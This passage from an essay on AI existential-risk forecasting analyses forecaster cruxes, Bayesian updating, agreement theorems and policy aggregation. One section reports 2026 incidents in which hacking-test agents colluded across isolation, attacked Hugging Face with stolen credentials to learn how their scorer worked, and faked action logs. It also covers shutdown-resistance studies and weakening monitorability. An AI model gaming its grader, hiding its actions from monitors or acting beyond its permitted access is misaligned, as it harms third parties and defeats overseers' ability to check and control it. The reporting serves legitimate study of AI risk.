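| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1.00% |

The best question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics mostly ignored the alignment researchers, and one explained that "they seem to think very differently to me". Beyond that, the concerned group mainly wanted to know about progress in alignment, while the skeptics wanted to see lethal technologies or AI systems that seek power. The two groups would find little of the same evidence informative.

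The skeptics also gave a lower probability than the concerned group did to alignment researchers halving their estimates. This is surprising, because people who think the danger is tiny might expect those who study it to become less worried over time. Perhaps the skeptics doubted that anything decisive would happen by 2030, or that the researchers would respond if it did.

Six questions had no value for the median member of either group. They included whether the US economy would average 4% annual growth until 2030, whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release, and whether at least four peer-reviewed examples would show AI models pursuing instrumentally convergent goals. Both groups considered such goals important to the risk, but some participants thought a demonstration would be too easy to produce, and one could not tell what would count. AI solving novel mathematical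 problems would have raised the median skeptic's estimate only to 0.12%.

### The strongest shared crux

METR, called ARC Evals at the time of the study, is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The strongest shared crux was whether METR or a project with similar objectives would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication", "effectively acquire resources" and "successfully evade being deactivated" when operating in the wild. Pairing each of the 11 skeptics with each of the 11 concerned participants gives 121 pairs. For 49 of them, either the ten-minute or the one-hour version of this question was expected to reduce disagreement more than any other question resolving by 2030.

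Rosenberg and colleagues work through the example of a skeptic, "Blake," and a concerned participant, "Yael," the pair on whom the question had the median effect.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of existential catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that METR finds the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Estimate if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

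The study combines their two chances of a positive finding into one, 22.17%, and reports that the gap should shrink on average to 21.48 points, or by 5.35%. That percentage comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement. Averaging the gaps directly gives a slightly smaller reduction:

0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7

On either calculation, the best shared crux reduces a gap of nearly 23 points by about one point. The reduction depends on whose probabilities one uses. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because she cannot expect her own estimate to move in either direction and Blake's hardly moves. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points, because he has reason to expect Yael's estimate to fall toward his.

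The group medians show a similar pattern. If METR found no such abilities by 2030, the concerned group's median estimate would fall from 25% to 22.78%, and the skeptics' would stay at 0.1%. If METR did find them, the skeptics' median would rise to 1%, but the concerned group's would stay at 25%. Some concerned participants thought the finding would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others would be reassured that testers had caught the problem early enough for people to respond.

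One skeptic did not find these abilities very alarming, because a model might barely pass the test, never use the abilities outside it and have no tendency to harm anyone. The skeptic also thought the finding would probably lead people to work harder on safety.

### How far can a skeptic expect to move?

The skeptics' small expected changes partly follow from their low starting estimates. Take someone at 0.1% who thinks there is a chance q that new evidence will one day bring them to 1%. In every other case, their estimate can fall no lower than zero. Since all the possible later estimates must average 0.1%,

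q × 1% ≤ 0.1%, so q ≤ 10%

The limit holds for any future date, because the same argument applies whenever the estimate first reaches 1%. Someone who sees a 30% chance of eventually estimating 1% should already estimate at least 0.3%. Likewise, a skeptic at the group's final median of 0.12% can see at most a 0.6% chance of ever reaching the concerned group's 20%.

The evidence for such a change would also have to be very strong. A probability of 0.12% means odds of about 1 to 832, and 20% means odds of 1 to 4, so the likelihood ratio must be

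832 / 4 = 208

A positive finding on the METR question would multiply the median skeptic's odds by about 10. Two independent findings of that strength would not close the gap, but three would more than close it. If METR found these abilities and AI also caused the two escalating disasters, the median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to about 12%, assuming these counted as independent evidence. They probably overlap a great deal, since both would show that capable AI can escape human control. The organizers did not ask what participants would believe after several of the events together, so the effect of one crux may understate how much a very eventful decade could change skeptics' estimates.

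The concerned group faces no comparable limit on moving down. Someone at 20% can consistently give an 80% chance to falling as low as 0.12%, provided that the remaining outcomes would make catastrophe nearly certain:

0.8 × 0.12% + 0.2 × 100% ≈ 20%

To fall that far, a worried person needs evidence just as strong as a skeptic would need to rise, but the worried person may reasonably expect to receive it. The concerned participants, however, did not expect such evidence. Even a theoretical solution to alignment would leave their median at 2%, about 17 times the skeptics' final estimate. Only an observation that almost never occurs in worlds heading for catastrophe could fully reassure them.

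Consistency limits only how people can expect their own beliefs to change. The tournament's superforecasters had a median estimate of 0.38% for AI extinction. If they were a single person, that person could consistently give at most about an 8% chance that their estimate would rise to 5%. The skeptics, most of whom were superforecasters, put the chance of the median reaching that level at 5%, close to the limit. The concerned group could consistently put it at 30% because they thought the superforecasters were underestimating the danger and would come to realize it.

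### The search for better questions

The study may have missed the best questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find better ones by interviewing three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change the estimate substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening. Some events depended on earlier ones, so each person's answers formed a branching tree.

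The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight skilled forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, judged how likely each event was and how it would affect their estimates. The researchers compared 13 of the questions with the ten most popular suitable AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in 40. Among questions resolving from 2050 to 2070, they were 11 times as informative, but that result was not statistically significant.

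The most informative of the questions compared for 2030 was whether AI systems would deprive people of basic powers on a large scale. For example, they might freeze assets, affecting at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year, or keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election. On average, the answer was worth 3.55% as much as knowing the eventual outcome for certain. The most informative question from the platforms, about success in aligning superintelligent AI, was worth 0.28%.

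The ninefold improvement is still small in absolute terms because the starting amount was very small, and the platforms had not set out to find questions that would change anyone's mind about extinction. The ratings also came from only eight people, who answered quickly and were all fairly skeptical. Still, McCaslin and colleagues found a familiar split between superforecasters, who preferred questions about concrete harms, and experts, who gave more weight to AI's capabilities and whether developers had aligned it. Better questions might therefore help each side learn more without bringing them much closer together.

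### The METR question in 2026

Events have since begun to test some of these forecasts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that models could not yet reliably complete important steps in replicating themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* addressed a question closer to the wording of the crux, examining the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR thought these agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. The agents could not yet make such deployments highly robust against security and monitoring, but METR expected this to change substantially within months.

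In July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve data that proved it had succeeded. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated through a shared software repository. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

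The agents had already worked out how to produce the required data without solving their tasks. They believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained it, and they hoped to learn at Hugging Face how the scorer worked. Some also developed a way to run one command while the record of their actions showed another. About 7% of the records METR examined contained such faked entries, though all the ones it noticed were small tests.

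| Ability in the crux | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Devising effective strategies for replication | Agents recruited other agents that OpenAI had already started. METR's agreed questions did not include whether they could copy themselves to new machines. |
| Acquiring resources effectively | Agents found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet, used a hacked cloud account and gained administrator access to the software repository. |
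| Evading deactivation in the wild | Many agents stopped at the same moment on July 12, for reasons METR does not know. Hugging Face cut off the others the next day. |

These findings do not satisfy the crux as worded. The agents acquired resources, but METR did not conclude that they could replicate themselves or avoid shutdown. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chances of success, because the results might help the group. This is hard to explain as self-preservation, although it shows agents pursuing a shared aim that outlasted any one of them. METR also agreed not to examine the attack on OpenAI's systems that continued after July 13, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

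Direct evidence on replication is mixed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two studies, one giving weak evidence that current models can replicate autonomously and the other giving weak evidence that they cannot. Neither showed a model replicating autonomously for long under realistic conditions. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that agents tried to copy themselves to another machine in a handful of laboratory tests, but found no confirmed cases outside research settings.

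The sides could still disagree about even a clear demonstration of shutdown resistance, because they may explain it with different theories. In *SurvAIval* (2026), agents that resisted a change gave their own fate as a reason in 37% of cases, their task in 30% and other people in 19%. But agents resisted in 64% of tests where a cost cut would remove an ordinary tool and in 51% where it would remove the agent itself. Much of this behavior may therefore have little to do with self-preservation.

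### A crux that may already have happened

Another of the 2023 questions was whether developers would try to disable or destroy one of their own AI systems, if it had cost at least $10 million, after it showed "power-seeking behavior". That question has probably been answered. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the main model involved, according to a statement quoted in a forum discussion of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

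This fits the question if the model cost that much, which seems likely, and if the attack counts as seeking power. McCaslin and colleagues asked a similar question and gave hacking and infiltrating key systems among their examples of such behavior. But OpenAI may have had another motive, since a reader in the discussion suspected that it wanted to protect research secrets.

If the event counts, the 2023 answers imply that the median concerned participant should now estimate 30% and the median skeptic 0.2%. The skeptic's estimate would have doubled from 0.1%, but the gap would have grown from about 25 percentage points to about 30. The question was one of the skeptics' five most informative for 2030.

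The attack should also make a positive METR finding by 2030 seem more likely. Suppose the median skeptic raised its probability from 1% to 50%. Using the skeptics' median answers, the new estimate of existential catastrophe would be

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 0.55%

This would be a large change for a skeptic, but still far below anyone in the concerned group.

Early reactions to the Hugging Face attack varied. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had assumed that a few agents were stealing answers, and the scale of their cooperation surprised her. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) wrote that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. A commenter suggested that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their tasks. In the discussion of METR's report, one reader thought people had predicted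 this general kind of behavior long ago, and another blamed ExploitGym for including so many impossible tasks. Someone who expected the behavior, or who blames the test for it, has little reason to change their estimate of the risk.

In a similar case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector. Several incidents are harder to blame on the design of a single test, though all of them happened during evaluations.

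In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the same institute, reported that many of the properties that help people monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. This could reduce the value of the METR crux, although it does not show that models can evade deactivation. The concerned group was supposed to become less worried if testers found nothing by 2030, but that result will be less reassuring if agents become better at hiding what they do.

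### Did forecasters change their minds?

The LEAP surveys offer a limited check on whether evidence brings experts and superforecasters closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its question about Nate Silver's scale in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times raised their expectations on average.

| Group | Average expected level, 2025 | Average expected level, 2026 |
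|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, so the difference between the groups fell by roughly half, from 0.36 to 0.17 levels. The most common view among superforecasters in 2025 was that AI would most likely be a "technology of the decade", like credit cards. In 2026, it was that AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", like electricity.

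Most people changed their forecasts much less than a change in the most popular answer might suggest. About 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% went up and 11% went down by more than a level. The averages therefore don't show the large changes some people made in opposite directions, even during nine months of rapid AI progress.

The two groups moved closer on how much AI will change society, but recent progress is easier to relate to that question than to the chance of a catastrophe. The survey also closed two months before the Hugging Face attack, so it cannot show whether seeing agents cooperate in violation of their instructions changed anyone's estimate of the danger.

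## Would ideally rational forecasters have converged?

In 2023, the two camps of well-informed people argued for eight weeks and finished with estimates of 0.12% and 20%. An outsider may suspect that at least one side was being unreasonable. A well-known theorem seems to confirm this, because it shows that perfectly rational people cannot go on disagreeing under certain conditions.

### The agreement theorem

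Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two people with the same prior must assign an event the same probability if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. Having the same prior means that they held the same probabilities before either of them received any evidence. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's current probability, knows that the other knows theirs, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

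Aumann's simplest example is a coin with an unknown bias. Two people consider every bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can infer what the other saw. Both now know of one head and one tail, so both revise their estimates to 1/2.

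Two ideally rational people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. In a version of another of Aumann's examples, Clara and Omar estimate the chance that a fair four-sided die shows 1 or 4. Clara learns whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), while Omar learns only whether it is a 4. The die shows 1, so Clara says 1/2 and Omar, who can rule out only the 4, says 1/3. Each could have worked out the other's answer in advance. But Omar can't be sure that Clara knew his answer, because the die might show 3, and then she could not have told whether he had seen a 4.

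Talking removes this last uncertainty. Once Omar announces 1/3, both know that the die does not show 4. If it showed 3, Clara would now know it and drop her estimate to zero. When she repeats 1/2 instead, Omar rules out 3 and also says 1/2.

The general proof uses the same idea. If Clara's estimate is common knowledge, it must be the same in every situation that their shared knowledge leaves open, so it equals the probability of the event given that shared knowledge alone. The same is true of Omar's estimate, and since they have the same prior, the two estimates must be equal.

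The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson argue in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, quoted by Econlib, that people who meet Aumann's conditions cannot honestly and knowingly disagree, because someone else's opinion is "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

### Which condition fails?

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament probably lacked common knowledge of each other's estimates, because Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. Participants in the 2023 study came much closer to common knowledge, since they spent two months explaining their estimates to each other. But they also had to trust that the other side's numbers were sincere.

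The assumption that forecasters started from the same prior is harder to defend in either study. The two camps of 2023, for example, reasoned from different precedents. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper on how groups should act when their members disagree, also identifies identical priors as the problematic assumption in practical disputes.

The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people should have the same prior, because people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann thought his own theorem might count against this, since people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily". He did not consider that decisive, because such people may still suspect each other of systematic errors. Orthodox Bayesians reject Harsanyi's view, and by their standard it was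 not irrational for the two camps to start with very different priors.

### What enough evidence would do

In 1962, the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about convergence that doesn't require two people to start with the same prior. They need only watch the same series of observations and agree on which events have some chance of happening, however small. Each should then be certain that, after enough observations, their probabilities for everything still to come will get close and stay close. Parmigiani (2012) reproduces the theorem in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*.

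The two camps' final medians can show how this might work. Suppose both camps see a series of independent signs and agree that each is twice as likely if AI will cause an existential catastrophe as it is if AI will not.

| Signs observed | Skeptic | Concerned participant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 20% | 20 points |
| 5 | 3.7% | 89% | 85 points |
| 10 | 55% | 99.6% | 44 points |
| 20 | 99.9% | Almost 100% | 0.1 points |

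The signs eventually outweigh the difference in priors, but after five signs the gap in percentage points is four times as wide as at the start. Someone who compared the two sides then might conclude that evidence was moving them further apart.

The theorem gives no date by which opinions must merge. Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* describes the evidence the theorem assumes, which keeps growing until it settles every question. Only the arrival of 2100 is sure to settle whether an AI catastrophe happens by that year. Ideal forecasters would then agree on whether it had happened, but too late to inform earlier decisions.

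Anyone in the 2022 tournament who literally meant zero violated the condition about possible events with respect to a colleague who gave even one in a million. Nielsen and Stewart add that people can be rational without meeting this condition. When there are infinitely many possible histories, as in an endless series of observations, two people can each be consistent and still disagree about which sets of histories have probability zero.

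### Moving apart on the same evidence

Both sides in the table agreed about what each sign meant. Without that agreement, the same observation can move two consistent people in opposite directions. Nielsen and Stewart imagine two polling experts before an election with four candidates. Candidates 1 and 2 belong to the Blue party, and candidates 3 and 4 belong to its rival, Green. Candidates 1 and 3 then win their primaries.

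| | Candidate 1 (Blue) | Candidate 2 (Blue) | Candidate 3 (Green) | Candidate 4 (Green) | Blue wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert, before | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 42% |
| Second expert, before | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 58% |
| First expert, after | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 33% |
| Second expert, after | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 67% |

The first expert thinks Blue has nominated its weaker candidate, and the second thinks it has nominated its stronger one. Both updated correctly, yet the gap between their estimates doubled. Two people's estimates move apart in this way exactly when the likelihood ratio is below 1 for the person with the lower estimate and above 1 for the person with the higher one.

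Something similar could easily happen with AI. Suppose that testers catch a model hiding a dangerous ability. A worried observer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% thinks this discovery is twice as probable in a world heading for catastrophe, because it shows that models deceive people. Their odds rise from 1:4 to 2:4, or 33%. A skeptic at 1% thinks the discovery is twice as probable in a safe world, because it shows that the testing works. Their odds fall from 1:99 to 1:198, or 0.5%. The ratio between their estimates grows from 20 to about 66. Participants in the 2023 study disagreed in this way about very fast economic growth, though the split did not match the two camps.

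The polling experts will soon find out which candidate is stronger, but the worried observer and the skeptic have no comparable way to check which of them interpreted the discovery correctly.

Nielsen and Stewart's examples show that a sound method of weighing evidence can produce this kind of divergence, which psychologists have often treated as a sign of bias. In a classic 1979 experiment, people who disagreed about the death penalty read the same conflicting studies of whether it deters crime, and ended up disagreeing more strongly. The psychologists Ross and Anderson wrote that no sound method of weighing evidence could lead to such behavior. The readers may have been biased, but their growing disagreement does not prove it.

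### Should equals split the difference?

Another person's disagreement is evidence, and philosophers dispute how much it should count when that person is an "epistemic peer", someone equally well informed and equally good at judging the question.

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) argues for giving a peer's conclusion the same weight as one's own. He imagines two friends who watch a horse race and disagree about which horse won. If one friend could reasonably be 70% confident of being right in every such dispute, then after 100 independent disputes that friend could be over 99.99% sure of having the better record, without ever checking a result. Elga considers this absurd, so he thinks each friend should be only 50% confident of being right.

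Christensen (2007) reaches a similar view in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, using an example closer to AI risk. Two meteorologists study the same data with the same models and have equally good records. One puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%. Christensen thinks it obvious that each should move toward the other's estimate.

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view needs a very strong assumption, that any body of evidence supports exactly one degree of confidence. Suppose the evidence allows more than one, and a person at 70% meets someone with the same evidence who is slightly less confident. If both recognize that either level is reasonable, Kelly sees no reason why they should have to change. In an earlier paper, *The epistemic significance of disagreement*, he admitted he found it unsettling that many people he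 respected disagreed with him about how to respond to disagreement, but he denied that this was a good reason to doubt his thesis.

Christensen answers with a case where something is at stake, in which two doctors agree on all the facts about a gravely ill patient but weigh them differently, so one gives a theory of the illness a 65% probability and the other gives it 35%. The first doctor's theory calls for an excruciating treatment, and Christensen thinks it would be wrong to prescribe it while admitting that the colleague's opinion is equally well supported. He seems right about cases where the difference determines what to do. Kelly's example also involves two nearly identical estimates, whereas the odds of the two camps in the AI dispute differed by a factor of about 200. Someone can accept that the same evidence can support slightly different estimates without accepting that it can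 support estimates so far apart.

Even so, Elga's view would not have required the two camps to converge, because he thinks people in complex disputes seldom count their opponents as peers. His example is Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They have already discussed souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself, she still expects Beth to be the mistaken one. If Ann thinks Beth is wrong often enough on related questions, learning that Beth disagrees should make Ann more confident in her own view.

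People's views on AI risk are similarly tied to their views on instrumental convergence, economic growth and how far to trust theoretical arguments, and each camp could point to what it saw as the other's mistakes on these. The dispute is therefore partly about whether there is any neutral way to judge competence. Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate on the tournament's first 38 resolved questions, which Christensen might take as grounds for treating them as peers. Someone in Ann's position, on either side, could answer that those questions had little to do with catastrophe.

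If both camps had agreed to split the difference, they would still have needed to choose a method. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%. If the lower camp multiplied its odds and the higher camp divided its odds by the same factor, they would meet at 1.7%.

### Looking for confirmation

None of this shows that the participants reasoned well. Aumann mentions the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or does not fit their earlier ideas. Karger and colleagues favor a similar explanation for the 2022 tournament, suggesting that people looked for evidence to confirm their views as the risk of being embarrassed by the facts became more remote. They had already described existential risk as a field with "slow accuracy feedback" in March 2022, three months before the tournament began.

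Their evidence is that strong believers in AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts only for the long run, and overestimated other people's forecasts. The first finding fits the explanation, but it also fits sincere and careful belief. Someone who expects a 20% risk spread evenly from 2022 to 2100 should give only about 0.6% for the first two years, and less if the danger comes from systems that nobody has built yet. Their forecasts will look ordinary for the near term and extreme for the long term even if they are equally careful with both. The pattern also depends on how the gap between forecasts is measured. As a ratio, the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' medians for extinction by AI was much larger for 2030 than for 2100.

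The second finding could come from an ordinary inference. Someone who finds an argument convincing has some reason to expect that others will too. Under Laplace's rule, a person who knows only their own reaction should give the next listener a two-in-three chance of sharing it. The same inference would lead skeptics to overestimate others' skepticism. The overestimates would be stronger evidence of bias if they persisted after people had seen each other's forecasts.

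The long wait for feedback probably can't explain all of the stubbornness. Scholars in other adversarial collaborations could usually run an experiment together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that they still rarely gave up their original theory, though they often came away with a more nuanced view of the problem. A better test would hold the subject and the date constant. Organizers could tell a random half of the forecasters that everyone's answers will be published and graded in two years, then see whether that half gives less extreme forecasts.

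The explanation applies to skeptics as much as to believers, since a quiet century would refute neither 0.1% nor 20%.

### Loyalty, careers and who joins

Friends, reputations and jobs may also influence estimates on both sides. An AI safety researcher who concluded that the danger was negligible might have to give up a career, a circle of friends and a sense of purpose. A superforecaster known for sober judgment might look naive to colleagues after giving a dramatic estimate. Companies that build AI have money at stake, so their staff might play the danger down, or play it up to make the product seem powerful. These pressures are a reason to check an estimate more carefully, but they are not evidence about the risk itself.

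Self-selection raises the average estimate among safety researchers. It can also lower the average at the companies and laboratories that build AI, if people who think AI is too dangerous to build stay out of them. In both cases the belief may have come before the job, so a link between the two does not show that the job shaped the belief.

The best evidence of group influence comes from the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, in which the strongest crux for each camp was whether its own people would change their minds. This could reflect loyalty, but it also fits Elga's view of how people should treat advisers they trust. If someone with good judgment changes their mind, they probably had a reason, and one can learn from the change without hearing the reason. The two explanations would imply different behavior if a group's opinion shifted for no good reason, for instance because a few prominent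 members had changed their minds and others copied them. A loyal member would follow the shift, while a careful one would ask how many of the others had reached the new view independently. Under either explanation, a group whose members all wait for its median to move will be slow to change its view.

Attributing the whole dispute to group interest would be too cynical. *Why They Disagree*, a study of AI-risk debates on a popular podcast, points out that the divisions persist even though both sides want AI to benefit humanity and want to avoid a catastrophe.

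### Newcomers and experts at a public talk

If group membership and old commitments make it hard for people to change their views, newcomers to the subject should change theirs more easily. A survey at a Harvard event in March 2026 gives some evidence. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. The physics teacher Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares and Kestin wrote, compares the answers of 89 people who completed the survey both before and after the event.

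| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

However, the newcomers already had views before the talk. The audience's median estimate was already around 50%, and people who knew little about the arguments started at about the same level as those who knew a lot. The fall among experts comes from only two people. There was no comparison group, and some attendees may have felt they were expected to sound more worried afterwards. The organizers asked about familiarity only after the talk, when people it had impressed may have been more willing to say they had known little beforehand.

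The pattern still fits rational updating quite well. An argument that an expert has already taken into account has a likelihood ratio of 1 when they hear it again, so they have no reason to change their estimate. But the pattern fits stubbornness equally well, and telling the two apart would require giving experts an argument that is new to them.

The newcomers also seem more open-minded than the 2023 skeptics partly because they started near 50%, where a given proportional change in odds makes the largest difference in percentage points. The Harvard audience's average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3. In 2023, the concerned group's median odds fell by the same factor, and the skeptics' changed by a factor of 1.2. If the newcomers started at 50%, their 12-point rise multiplied their odds by about 1.6. A skeptic who started at 0.1% and found the talk just as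 persuasive would have ended at 0.16%.

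## Can estimates that do not converge still guide policy?

Governments have to decide what to do about AI while the estimates remain far apart. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policymakers should leave these probabilities out of their decisions.

### Reasons that citizens can check

A government that restricts people owes them an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal democracy should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on openly releasing AI models for anyone to download and adapt. The ban would most hurt the companies and researchers who benefit from open models, and they could fairly ask why it was needed. If a minister replied that the median expert sees a 3% chance of extinction, they would ask where the 3% came from. Participants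 in the 2022 tournament gave reasons for their estimates, but Narayanan and Kapoor found mostly speculation that anyone could offer, such as the idea that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that a guess gains authority when it is given as a number. Most probabilities people see, such as an insurer's, come from an established method, so people tend to trust an estimate of risk more when it has a percentage attached. Policymakers then reduce the percentage to a vague impression. For example, Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for figures about a thousand times lower, which suggests that they too have a rough idea of which probabilities would be alarming.

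They object only to using these estimates in public policy. They accept forecasting as research and think it may help companies and other private decision makers. They also praise the 2022 tournament for publishing its participants' reasoning, but they want governments to ignore surveys that report only an average.

Defenders of forecasting reply that anyone who takes a position on AI policy is already making a forecast, and that words hide how much people disagree. "Negligible", a word Narayanan and Kapoor use, could mean one in a thousand to one reader and one in a billion to another. Numbers also make contradictions easier to spot. Suppose an official puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, but also sees a 1% chance of a major AI-enabled cyberattack that would raise the risk to one in a thousand. The official's estimate should then be at least 1% of one in a thousand, or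 ten in a million. The mistake would have been hard to notice if the official had called the catastrophe "very unlikely" and the attack "a wake-up call".

Readers can also use published numbers to hold forecasters to account and see how opinion changes. On Metaculus, the combined probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11. Russia invaded on February 24. An official following the forecasts would have seen the estimated risk rise while commentators were still contradicting each other.

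Forecasters are much harder to hold accountable for estimates about 2100, because success on short-range questions does not show who is right about catastrophe. Defenders of these estimates have a good case for publishing and revising them, but a government still needs reasons it can give to the people it restricts. It could cite evidence directly, such as a test in which a model broke out of its computer.

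### Does unreliability favor doing nothing?

Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader of their essay asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk reliably. Unreliable forecasts could understate the risk as well as overstate it.

Narayanan and Kapoor concentrate on overestimates because, they argue, advocates of restrictions on freedom rely on high estimates and carry the burden of proof. This is a reasonable rule for deciding who has to argue first, but it does not show that the risk is small. People who face a risk from a company's product also have a claim on the state, and they could ask it to justify not restricting the company.

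The essay recommends policies that suit a range of estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". The same reader asked whether policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. The recommendation works better as a way of choosing what to do first than as a complete rule, because a complete rule would exclude measures like fire insurance, which loses money for everyone whose house doesn't burn down.

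### Why averaging does not settle it

A government might hope to avoid choosing between the camps by combining their estimates. The ordinary average of the final medians in the 2023 study, 0.12% and 20%, is about 10%. The alternative is to take the geometric mean of the odds, by multiplying the two odds together and taking the square root:

√(1/832 × 1/4) ≈ 1/58, or about 1.7%

The ordinary average is right if one camp's estimate is correct and the government has no idea which. The government then faces a 50% chance that the risk is 20% and a 50% chance that it is 0.12%, for an overall risk of about 10%. The geometric mean makes more sense if both camps are estimating the same thing and each could be too high or too low by some factor, so that their errors partly cancel.

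Very low estimates barely change the ordinary average but can determine the geometric mean. If the skeptics had said one in a billion, the ordinary average would still be 10%, but the geometric mean would fall to about 0.0016%. If even one skeptic had said zero, the geometric mean would be zero, whatever everyone else thought.

Each method has a technical advantage. If both camps see evidence that multiplies their odds by eight, the geometric mean of the odds also rises eightfold, so the government gets the same result whether it combines the estimates before or after the evidence arrives. The ordinary average would give 47% if the government combined the estimates first and 34% if it combined them afterward.

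But the geometric method can produce probabilities that do not add up to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of three experts who know that exactly one of three events will happen. Each expert gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric method gives every event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%, while ordinary averaging gives each event a third.

A commenter on that post replied that the geometric method, like the median, consistently beats the ordinary average on single yes-or-no questions at Metaculus. That result is useful for similar questions, but nobody can run the same comparison on AI catastrophes.

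Two other examples from the discussion show why no formula can work from the numbers alone. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The ordinary average is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket look like a bargain, so averaging is foolish here. In the second, ten people give the same estimates for the chance that someone will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine say 1 in 100 million because the sequence is long and a match seems improbable. The tenth has looked up the sequence and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, so 1 in 10 is the best of the ten estimates.

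A skeptic may regard the concerned camp as the tenth person in the lottery example, while a concerned researcher may feel like the tenth person in the virus example. To choose a formula, a government has to decide which view is closer to the truth, which is what the two camps disagree about. Weighting the camps raises the same problem. If the skeptics' estimate counts nine times as much as the concerned camp's, the ordinary average falls from 10% to 2.1%.

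### Which decisions depend on the number?

A government may not need an exact probability if it would do the same thing at either end of the range. Rosenberg and colleagues quote a skeptic who thought policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, because both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". Another skeptic wrote that even a 1% risk is high, and many of the skeptics considered their own estimates worryingly high.

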